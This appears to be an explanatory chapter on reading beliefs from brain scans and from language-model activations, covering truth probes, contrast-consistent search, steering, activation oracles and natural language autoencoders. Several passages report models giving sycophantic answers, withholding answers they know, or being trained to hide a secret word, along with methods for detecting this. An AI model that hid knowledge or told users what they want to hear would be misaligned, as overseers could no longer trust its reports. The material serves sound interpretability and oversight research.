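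Harris and colleagues suggested that people finally accept or reject a statement using fairly primitive processes related to pleasure, and that "false propositions might actually disgust us". These are strong conclusions to draw from the location of brain activity. One of the regions they had in mind, the anterior insula, is active in many other situations, so activity there is weak evidence of disgust.

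A later study by Harris and others, *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, concluded that the difference in brain activity between believing and disbelieving was similar for religious and nonreligious statements. It proposed "belief-detection" as a possible substitute for lie detection. That would require the same difference to appear reliably, and results so far are mixed. *The truth is in there* (2024) found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead, fell further when people disbelieved a statement than when they believed it, most clearly while they were deciding. *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* (2025) found a similar difference in the same area, but only while people were reading the statement, not while they were deciding.

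These are also average differences over many statements, whereas a readout has to work on one statement at a time. In *Single trial decoding of belief decision making from EEG and fMRI data*, Douglas, Lau and colleagues (2013) trained classifiers to predict whether a person would accept or reject each statement, using fMRI and electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. But the researchers took the person's own answer as the truth about what they believed, so a classifier could score well by detecting the decision to answer "true", even if the person was lying.

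In *Shared disbelief and shared belief* (2025), people in a scanner listened to stories after being told how credible the speaker was. The researchers studied how this information and each listener's eventual belief separately affected the similarity between listeners' brain activity. This kind of comparison can show that believing a story changes how people process it, but it isn't a method for finding out what one person believes.

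*A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain*, also from 2025, studies something closer to degrees of belief. It reports evidence that different voxels respond most strongly to different ranges of probability. If so, one voxel might be most active when an event seems 30% likely and another when it seems 80% likely. Researchers who looked only for a region whose activity rises steadily with probability would miss this pattern.

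Other researchers can decode what someone has in mind without learning whether the person believes anything about it. Ding, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep*, recorded individual neurons through electrodes in people's brains while each person watched a video once. They used the recordings to train a model that predicted when each person was recalling particular people or places. But someone who is recalling a place may be remembering something true about it or imagining something false. Harris's experiments have the opposite limitation. A belief consists of a proposition and an attitude towards it, and these experiments test for the attitude, but the experimenters already know the proposition because they put it on the screen.

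### Did you see this face?

Memory provides a better test, because researchers can control what happened and then find out what people think happened. Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010), in *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states and past experience*, had 16 people memorise 210 faces. About an hour later, the participants looked at 400 faces in a scanner, half of them new. For each face they chose one of five answers: they remembered studying it, they were sure they had studied it, they were unsure but thought they had, they were unsure but thought it was new, or they were sure it was new. They were right 71% of the time.

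The researchers trained classifiers on the fMRI patterns and scored them on the same scale as Ines's quiz, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored 0.83 at distinguishing old faces that people had recognised from new faces that people had called new. Because people were right about all of these faces, the score doesn't show whether the classifier was detecting what they thought or whether they had really seen the face before.

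So the researchers separated whether people had seen a face from whether they thought they had. Among faces people had studied, the classifier scored 0.75 at telling the ones they recognised from the ones they took to be new. Among new faces, it scored 0.70 at telling the ones they wrongly thought they had seen from the rest. It did much worse at telling old faces from new ones when people had given the same answer to both, scoring 0.59 when they were unsure but said "old" and 0.51 when they were unsure but said "new". Rissman and colleagues suspect that even the 0.59 may reflect small differences in how familiar the faces felt.

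As with Maxi's chocolate, belief and fact differed only when someone was mistaken, and in those cases the brain patterns mostly followed the belief. A classifier trained on other people's brain scans did about as well as one trained on the person's own. When the researchers looked only at answers people were unsure of, the scores for recognition fell to 0.67 and 0.66, so part of the original result may have come from people's confidence. The rest still suggests that the classifier was detecting whether people thought they had seen a face before.

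However, the classifier could do this only while people were trying to remember. In a second experiment, seven people looked at faces and said whether each was male or female. The classifier's score for telling old faces from new ones was 0.56, too close to chance for the researchers to rely on with so few people. The score rose to 0.71 when the same people judged whether they had seen the faces before. The classifier seems to detect a judgement someone is making, not a belief they hold but aren't thinking about.

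Courts would usually rather know what happened than what a suspect believes. An American court heard evidence from an EEG test of recognition in 2001, and a court in India later admitted brain recordings in a murder trial as evidence that the suspect knew things only the killer could have known. But innocent people can also learn details of a crime. *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes an experiment in which one group planned and carried out a mock theft, another only planned it, and a third only learned about half of the details. Researchers could tell from fMRI patterns whether someone knew a detail, but not which group they belonged to. Rissman and Murphy (2024), in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*, still describe forensic use as a theoretical possibility.

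### Hiding a memory from the scanner

A suspect might also try to beat the test. Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues (2015), in *Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns*, showed 24 men 200 faces, twice each, and scanned them the next day as they looked at the old faces mixed with 200 new ones. For half the session, the men said truthfully whether they recognised each face. Then the researchers asked them to fool the computer. When they recognised a face, they were to answer "new" and concentrate on things like the lighting and outlines in the photograph. When they didn't, they were to answer "old" and call up memories of somebody who looked similar.

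A classifier trained on truthful answers scored 0.67 on other truthful answers but only 0.51 when the men were hiding what they remembered. Even among the most confident tenth of its predictions, only 52% were right when the men were hiding their memories, compared with 73% when they answered truthfully.

The timing indicates that the men recognised a face first and covered up the recognition afterwards. Between four and six seconds after a face appeared, the score was 0.55, slightly above chance, and it tended to be higher in men with better memories. When the researchers applied the classifier for that early moment to brain activity a few seconds later, the score dropped to 0.43. This is below chance, so the classifier now tended to get recognised and new faces the wrong way round.

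When the researchers trained the classifier on the men's attempts at concealment, it scored 0.78 on other such attempts but only 0.52 on truthful answers. It was probably detecting the two strategies, because studying the lighting and thinking of an acquaintance are very different activities. An interrogator using this method would need to know which strategies a suspect was using and have examples where the truth was already known.

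The men could follow the instructions only if they knew whether they recognised each face, so their judgement was still guiding their behaviour when the original classifier failed to detect it. They could keep the same judgement about a face and still change whatever the classifier had learned to rely on in truthful answers.

### What the experimenter can use and what the brain can use

Many neuroscientists treat being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity as strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this assumption "the decoder's dictum" and argue in *Decoding the Brain* that it is false.

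There is a reasonable argument for it. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to decode it. A neuron can do this by adding up the signals it receives, with some weighted more than others. Researchers mostly use linear classifiers, which also add up weighted activity, as the probe with the formula 3a − b did. So if a linear classifier can extract some information, it seems a neuron could too.

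Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use any difference between the patterns that helps it assign the right labels, whether or not the brain uses that difference. Their best example is the direction of motion. Neuroscientists have good evidence that a region called V5/MT+ specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to direction. Fewer than half of the cells in V1, an earlier visual region, are sensitive to motion. Yet in one study a classifier identified motion correctly 86% of the time from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. This is probably because some directions produce slightly stronger overall responses in V1, which helps a classifier but has little to do with how the brain represents motion.

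*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* makes a similar point with a simulation in which binary numbers stood in for the brain's code. Researchers decoded these numbers using features of their decimal forms (1101, for example, is 13 in decimal). This worked because each decimal number corresponds to exactly one binary number, so it didn't show that the code was decimal. In the same way, researchers may be able to decode brain activity using features they have chosen, even if the brain represents things quite differently.

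Failing to decode something doesn't show that it is absent either. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show that certain regions strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at. But a classifier applied to fMRI data from the same regions could recover only the angle from which the monkey saw the face, not whose face it was. Likewise, when the score fell to 0.51 in Uncapher's study, the men obviously still recognised the faces.

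A readout may not need to find the information that the brain uses. A doctor can diagnose an infection from a patient's temperature even though the temperature isn't the infection, and a court would need only a pattern that reliably accompanied recognising a face. Ritchie and colleagues' argument is about what the brain represents, so it doesn't rule this out. But a sign that accompanies a belief is useful only while the two occur together, and Uncapher's participants could prevent that after a few minutes' instruction.

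A stronger test connects what researchers decode with what people do. In one experiment, people had to tell shapes apart. Researchers could decode the shape's category from one visual area only when the person answered correctly. They could decode it from a second area whether or not the answer was right, so people probably didn't base their answers on the information there. Ritchie and colleagues think even this kind of link isn't enough, because a region may hold information that correlates with behaviour but that the rest of the brain can't use in that form.

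Ritchie and colleagues would prefer a psychological theory that predicts behaviour from the arrangement of brain patterns. A linear classifier draws a boundary between two categories, such as animals and objects. If the brain makes the distinction in a similar way, people should be quick to classify pictures whose patterns are far from the boundary and slow to classify those whose patterns are close to it. Two studies, one using fMRI and the other recording the brain's magnetic fields, found this. Ritchie and colleagues accept that such results don't settle what the brain represents, and the studies concerned pictures, not beliefs. Researchers could try the same test on recognised faces, then see whether it still worked when people were hiding what they remembered. Probes on neural networks also leave open whether the network uses the information they detect, but researchers can test this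 by steering the model as well.

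## Whether a probe on a network's activations finds belief

When a language model processes the sentence "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", its activations may encode that the sentence is false. A truth probe is a classifier trained to tell true sentences from false ones using only these activations. Such probes often work well, but it is less clear whether they detect what the model believes, what is true, or something that usually accompanies both.

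### Training a probe on true and false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect that models keep track of truth. Text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while text that says "The Earth orbits the sun" may go on to other planets. A model that can tell true sentences from false ones should therefore predict the next words better. They trained their probe as follows:

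1. They wrote 6,084 sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Most came from tables of facts. The row for hydrogen gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a number from another row gave the false version, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".
2. They ran each sentence through OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook with 32 layers, and recorded the 4,096 activations at one layer.
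3. They trained a small neural network to predict from these numbers whether the sentence was true.
4. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning what true sentences about cities look like.

A classifier trained on the best of the five OPT layers the researchers tried had an average accuracy of 71%, ranging from 61% for sentences about animals to 81% for cities. With a second model, LLaMA 2, the average was 83%. A classifier trained in the same way on an older model, BERT, averaged only 54%, so the wording of the sentences revealed little about whether they were true. When the researchers gave OPT a few labelled examples and asked it to judge the next sentence, it did no better than the BERT classifier.

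This could suggest that OPT had knowledge it couldn't express. But its poor answers don't show that it was hiding anything, because it was trained only to predict text, without the later training that teaches models to answer questions.

### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. They then negated some of the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing, so the probes had not learned to detect truth. They had learned something more complicated than ignoring "not", because a probe that did that would have been wrong about the negated sentence whenever it was right about the original, and would have scored about 18%.

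Extra training didn't help much. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on 550 negated sentences about companies and on all the original sentences, which included the positive version of every test sentence. These probes scored between 53% and 60% on the negated facts. Overall, negating the sentences cut accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

Anyone who believes that comets are icy will also reject "Comets aren't icy". The probes in the first set were trained on hardly any negations, so they could do well by detecting "true and not negated" instead of "true". Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier trained on pictures of cows only on grass and camels only on sand. It may learn to recognise the grass, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

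### Looking for a contradiction

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to train a probe without labels. Labels limit a probe to questions that people can already answer, and a model might one day know things that its developers don't. The researchers relied instead on the logical fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

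Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the model's activations for both. They then subtract the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe turns the two sets of activations into two probabilities of being true, p₊ for the "yes" version and p₋ for the "no" version. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

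loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term rewards consistency, because it is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because it is zero when the lower probability is 0. The table shows why the method needs both.

| p₊ ("yes") | p₋ ("no") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
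| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe trained on only the first term could score perfectly by giving 0.5 to everything, and one trained on only the second could do so by giving 0 to everything. The loss is always lower for 0.9 and 0.1 than for 0.6 and 0.4, so training pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model is only 60% sure. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the method could therefore at best reveal what a model believes outright, not its degrees of belief. The last two rows have the same loss, so the method can sort answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues took whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so a probe could never score below 50%.

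They tested six models on ten sets of questions. Leaving out one model that had trained on most of the questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. A more interesting test put several wrongly answered questions before each new one, to see whether the model would continue the pattern. Most models didn't, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In this case at least, the probe was detecting something that the misleading examples hadn't changed.

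The method did badly on plain sentences and their negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30b, the probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe was detecting the word "not", even though the researchers had subtracted the averages.

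Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that you can't tell from a low loss what a probe has found. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as containing the letter k, a probe could return 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question. The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce such a probe. Whether it would depends on which differences stand out most in the activations.

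Farquhar and colleagues therefore added other conspicuous features to the prompts. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended half the prompts with "Banana" and half with "Shed". Many of the probes then sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In another version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The prompt had introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so her opinion was a good guide to what the text would say next and may well matter more for predicting the text than what the review says.

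### Four standards for a belief

After these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for deciding whether something inside a model resembles a belief. It should be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used by the model. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and something that isn't a belief can meet any one of them.

They ask for accuracy because beliefs should help to explain why models perform so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't. This requirement applies only to questions that the model should be able to answer. Similarly, an interpreter of an unknown language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. However, researchers can label only settled questions, and on those, "true" coincides with "true and widely accepted" and "true and easy to check online", so accuracy alone doesn't show which of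 these a probe detects. Sometimes a probe for another property even scores better than a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data included the sentence "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is widely accepted but not clearly true. If it is labeled "true", a probe for common opinion gets it right, and a probe for truth may not.

Coherence means that a probe's readings should fit together. If a probe shows that a model believes Paris is in France and that Proust was French, it should also show that the model believes the two claims joined by "and", in either order. Without this, it would be hard to say what the model believed. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, the probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should add up to 1, though nobody knows which it is. But coherence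 doesn't show that a probe has found belief, because other properties can satisfy it too. The probability that a sentence is both true and widely accepted and the probability that it isn't both should also add up to 1. Truth in the Sherlock Holmes stories also obeys logic fairly well, so a probe that tracked it could give coherent readings without measuring what the model believes about London.

Uniformity is useful because if the same probe works for cities, chemistry and arithmetic, researchers can have some confidence in it on a subject where they have no labels. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth differently in each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them that anyone could read out. A probe that works across subjects might also be detecting something other than truth, such as "what textbooks say", which applies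 to chemistry as much as to cities.

The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it works out what to write. Levinstein and Herrmann explain why with a story about an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing whatever his uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or buy shares on the basis of them. A probe could likewise make accurate predictions from activations that represent something else in the model. Representations other than beliefs also meet this criterion. A representation of what the user wants to hear may strongly affect a model's answers, and so may an assumption adopted only for the task at hand, like the engineer's assumption that the footbridge is crowded.

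### Testing probes where the model is wrong

Herrmann and Levinstein begin with true beliefs and leave systematically false ones for later. That makes sense as a first step, but the informative cases are those in which the model is wrong. When the model is right, a probe that tracks the facts gives the same answers as one that tracks the model's beliefs. Similarly, before anyone has moved the chocolate, a child can correctly say where Maxi will look just by knowing where the chocolate is.

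Suppose a model takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia and plans a visit to the national parliament there. Researchers run "Canberra is the capital of Australia" through it. If the probe returns "false", its output matches the model's view rather than the fact. It might instead return "true" because the correct information was somewhere in the activations, although the model didn't rely on it, or because the sentence resembled others labeled "true".

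Training a probe to predict whether statements are true makes this worse, because training penalizes it for matching the model's mistaken beliefs. The probe can therefore improve its score by departing from the model's beliefs wherever the activations allow. Labels based on what the model consistently says and does would avoid this problem.

If a probe's output matches the model's mistakes, that isn't enough to show that it detects belief, because a probe that detected only the answer the model was about to give would match them too. Brain researchers have the same problem when they use people's own answers as the standard. A convincing test would need a case where the model is wrong and also doesn't say what it thinks. If the probe's output matched the model's mistaken view, rather than the fact or the answer it gave, the result would be hard to explain as anything but a readout of belief.

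Few experiments come close to testing whether a probe finds belief, since nearly all of them label sentences by whether they are true, not by whether the model believes them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) draws a useful distinction between refusal and correctness. Refusing to answer is the model's own decision, so the activations must contain some trace of it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, so the model need not represent it at all.

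### Layers, difficulty and instructions

If a probe uses a weighted sum of activations, its weights define a direction in the space of activations. For the earlier probe with the score 3a − b, that direction is (3, −1). Researchers call it a truth direction when true sentences lie further along it than false ones. Recent studies have tested how well such directions separate true from false sentences that weren't used to find them.

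Some of the trouble with negation depends on which layer researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes separated true sentences of this kind from false ones almost perfectly. The researchers then tested the probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". On the scale used for Ines's quiz, where 0.5 is chance, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, which means they had the true and false sentences almost exactly the wrong way round. Probes from the middle layers got both the affirmative and the negated sentences right.

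Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions. When a sentence contains "not", true and false swap places along the first direction but stay the same along the second. At layer 7, the first direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the second for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the second accounted for more than the first. A natural reading is that the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together, and that the model incorporates "not" only later.

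This can't fully explain what went wrong for Levinstein and Herrmann, who took their activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. They also used an older model, a more complicated probe and more varied sentences, and any of these might have made a difference.

Probes have trouble with harder sentences at every layer. One set had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". At layer 25, a probe trained on these sentences scored 0.82, but a probe trained on lists of only two cities scored 0.57 on them. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", did well on other such sums but much worse on sums with two operations, and worse still with three. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare these results with the models' own answers, so we can't tell whether the probes missed a belief or the models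 hadn't worked out the answer and so had no belief to find.

Asking a question also changed the activations. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a sentence about cities, the truth direction they found was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. With the question, a probe trained on simple sums scored 1.0 on sentences about cities, up from 0.96. The improvement was larger for probes trained on sums with two operations. Similarly, brain classifiers detected whether people recognised a face only while they were trying to remember. Perhaps the model evaluates whether a sentence is true only when asked.

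### General and specific truth directions

Some researchers have concluded from failures like these that models have several separate notions of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific truth directions exist side by side. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statement:

- true by definition ("A triangle has three sides")
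- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. That is strong evidence of uniformity, but the success with fiction and ethics is a reason to hesitate before calling the shared direction "belief". Readers who know the story believe only that Frodo carries a ring *in the story*, and the model may represent the sentence that way. But the direction might also mark something broader, such as what it would be right to say in the circumstances.

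The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two other tests. In one, the model played a dishonest person. The other tested sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. This second test came closer than most experiments to using the model's own view as the standard. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie.

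The model may have changed its mind, though. Deferring to someone with a doctorate in mathematics on a mathematics question is often sensible. If the model came to accept the user's answer, it wasn't lying, and a good belief probe shouldn't have flagged its answer. Ying and colleagues would need to show that the model still held its first view, for example by checking whether it returned to that view in later calculations.

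A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each kind, including sycophancy. So a general direction existed, even though probes trained on one kind hadn't found it. The researchers then removed the general directions from the activations and trained a new probe for each kind of statement on what was left. Each new probe still worked on its own kind but was close to chance on the others. The researchers also found directions that several kinds shared, but not all of them.

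Ying and colleagues could also predict which probes would transfer. Researchers usually compare two directions by the angle between them, counting every dimension of the activations equally. This measure explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. When Ying and colleagues gave more weight to the dimensions along which the activations varied, the measure explained 98%. Two probes may therefore point in quite different directions and still give similar results, because most of the 8,192 dimensions hardly change from one sentence to the next.

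The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot seems to make the model's activations for sycophancy less like those for the other kinds of truth. Probes trained on the first four kinds scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the original 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that works on one version of a model may fail on another.

### Changing the activations

Steering can help show whether a model relies on what a probe detects. In the simplest test, which Herrmann and Levinstein describe, researchers ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true. They then shift its activations towards the "false" end of a truth direction and ask again. If such shifts regularly make its answers worse, the model was probably using something along that direction.

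Ying and colleagues steered a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specific directions raised the ratio of right to wrong by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction, which had worked as a probe for every kind of statement, lowered it by about 7%.

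Both effects are small, and steering mostly strengthened answers that the model already favoured. The general direction may have been at a disadvantage because it also included sycophancy, while the questions were all factual. But Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction could be only a mixture of specific ones, one that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use as a single direction. If so, the direction that best meets the criterion of uniformity does poorly on the criterion of use, and no single direction meets all four criteria.

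Steering a model's answer to "true or false?" also can't distinguish a belief from a plan to say "true". Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing whether steering changes the model's other decisions. Researchers could push the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then tell it that it is raining and offer it an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If it now takes the newspaper, the change has affected a decision even though nobody asked whether umbrellas work. Beliefs have this kind of effect, but a plan to say "true" wouldn't. But researchers need to know what the model is trying to do before they can predict its choice. A model trying to get its user wet would also benefit from true beliefs about umbrellas, but it would choose differently.

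### Do the activations hold more than the answer?

Probes would be most useful if they revealed things a model knows but doesn't say. Early results suggested that they could. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that probes and direct questions sometimes did better on different inputs, so combining them improved accuracy.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty questions with known answers to calculate the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers. For each new question, they chose the answer whose activations lay furthest in that direction. On a set of four-option science questions, this gave 80% accuracy for the model Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 48% for choosing the answer whose words the model assigned the highest probability. But the probability of an answer's words is a poor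 guide to what a model would say if asked to choose. Azaria and Mitchell had already warned that such probabilities depend heavily on how common the words are.

The gains were largest, at 38 to 52 percentage points, on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. One would expect a text predictor to output falsehoods here that it could have identified as false, as with Sydney and Canberra. However, the right answers in that test may also be more cautious in tone, and fifty examples could be enough to train a probe to pick the more cautious answer.

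The direction stopped helping when a model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had the model write five answers to each trivia question, then used the direction from the science questions to choose one. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's usual answer. They attribute the failure to the difference in format between these longer answers and the short ones they had used to find the direction.

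Other recent studies have found much smaller gaps. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first predicted a model's errors from its output alone, then added its activations. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the score by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a second task, which depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were below 0.01, but the output alone already gave nearly perfect predictions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared activations with features of the question, such as its general difficulty. Activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. A probe that seems to detect whether a model knows something may often be detecting how hard the question is.

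A probe may instead be detecting what a wrong answer looks like. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of the visible text predict the correctness of a freely written answer at least as well as activations do. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) suggests this might happen when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, because the signals of truth in its activations then depend on patterns in the answer it has just written. When the model has the knowledge, those signals depend mostly on information passing from the question to the answer.

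*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* then tested for hidden knowledge with a puzzle whose wording gave no clue to the answer. An ant walks on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a statement about where it ends up is true. On long paths the model couldn't track the ant, and neither its output nor the probe did much better than chance (0.54 and 0.58). On short paths, which the model could partly work out, the output scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. So activations can hold more information than the answer does, at least when the model has partly solved the problem. It remains an open question whether such a partial solution counts as a belief.

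*Revealing economic facts* (2025) also found this gap, in models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. A simple formula, trained on a few dozen labelled examples and applied to a model's activations, often estimated the less common economic statistics better than the model's text did. But the formula may account for some of that improvement. Activations for a region might reflect its wealth and the size of its cities, and the formula could combine these into an estimate that the model never made. The study partly answers this by showing that the method also worked for statistics with no labelled examples of their own, though the formula still had to learn from labelled examples of other statistics.

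The case for hidden knowledge is stronger when something stops the model from giving its best answer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) trained a probe on the model Minerva-7B, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the name they asserted was correct. The study concludes that under some prompts the model overrides a correct answer that is available inside it.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the police test in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives. The method presents a question with several possible answers and uses the model's activations to identify the one the model recognises as correct. This recognition signal stayed high when the model withheld an answer it knew. After a technique called unlearning removed the knowledge, the signal dropped to the level of questions the model had never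 been able to answer. The method could therefore distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't, which is impossible from the answers alone. People in a scanner defeated a similar test by thinking about the lighting in a photograph, but they had instructions for disguising what they recognised. A model that only withholds an answer may still show in its activations that it recognises the answer.

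## Translating a model's activations into sentences

As Chalmers pointed out, probes can't discover a thought that nobody anticipated. An activation translator is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences. It can reveal something nobody was looking for, but it can also make things up.

### Asking questions about activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained translators that answer questions about a model's activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study (the target) with some extra training. Its prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are placeholders for three activations the target produced while reading a film review that the oracle doesn't see.

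Near the start of the oracle's computation, the program rescales each of the target's activations to the length of the oracle's own activation at that position, then adds the two together. In two dimensions, suppose the oracle's activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the target's is (0, 20). The program rescales the target's to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

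Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target had an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about the target's behavior. In the second, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. The researchers knew the right answers because they had the text.

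They then tested the oracles on information that wasn't in the text. They took 20 copies of a model, each trained to help users guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. It had been trained only on activations from the original model. When the secret was an encoded instruction the model was following, the oracle did only slightly better than earlier methods (59% against 52%). For one of the three kinds of secret they tested, a method that used only prompts beat the oracle.

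Anthropic has experimented with oracles in its safety assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6. One drawback is that the question gives the oracle a clue. If researchers ask whether the target thinks a user is Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" without using the activations, much as a witness may agree that a car was red because a lawyer suggested it.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

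Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their translator receives a single activation and a fixed instruction to describe it. The difficulty is in training it, because nobody knows what the right description would be. The team, at Anthropic, therefore judged each description by whether a second model could rebuild the activation from it. Together the two models form a natural language autoencoder, which works like this:

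1. The target reads some text, and the program records its activation for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The first model, which began as a copy of the target, receives this activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. The second model, also begun as a copy but cut off after the same layer, reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers.
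4. The program measures how far the new list is from the original activation.
5. Training adjusts the second model to reduce this distance and rewards the first for descriptions that lead to smaller distances.

If h is the original activation, z the description and r(z) the activation rebuilt from it, the loss is the average over many activations of

‖h − r(z)‖²

The error is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. To make it easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the baseline error from always answering with the average activation. The fraction of variance explained is 1 minus the error divided by the baseline error, so 0 means no better than the average and 1 means a perfect match.

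Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and using it in place of either activation gives a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the second model rebuilds them as (0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7), the squared error is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.1 for each, and the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. The autoencoders for the Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

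The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. Without preparation, the first model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it to imitate summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had read each text and guessed what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. This preparation alone explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. In the later training, a penalty kept the first model from moving too far from this style.

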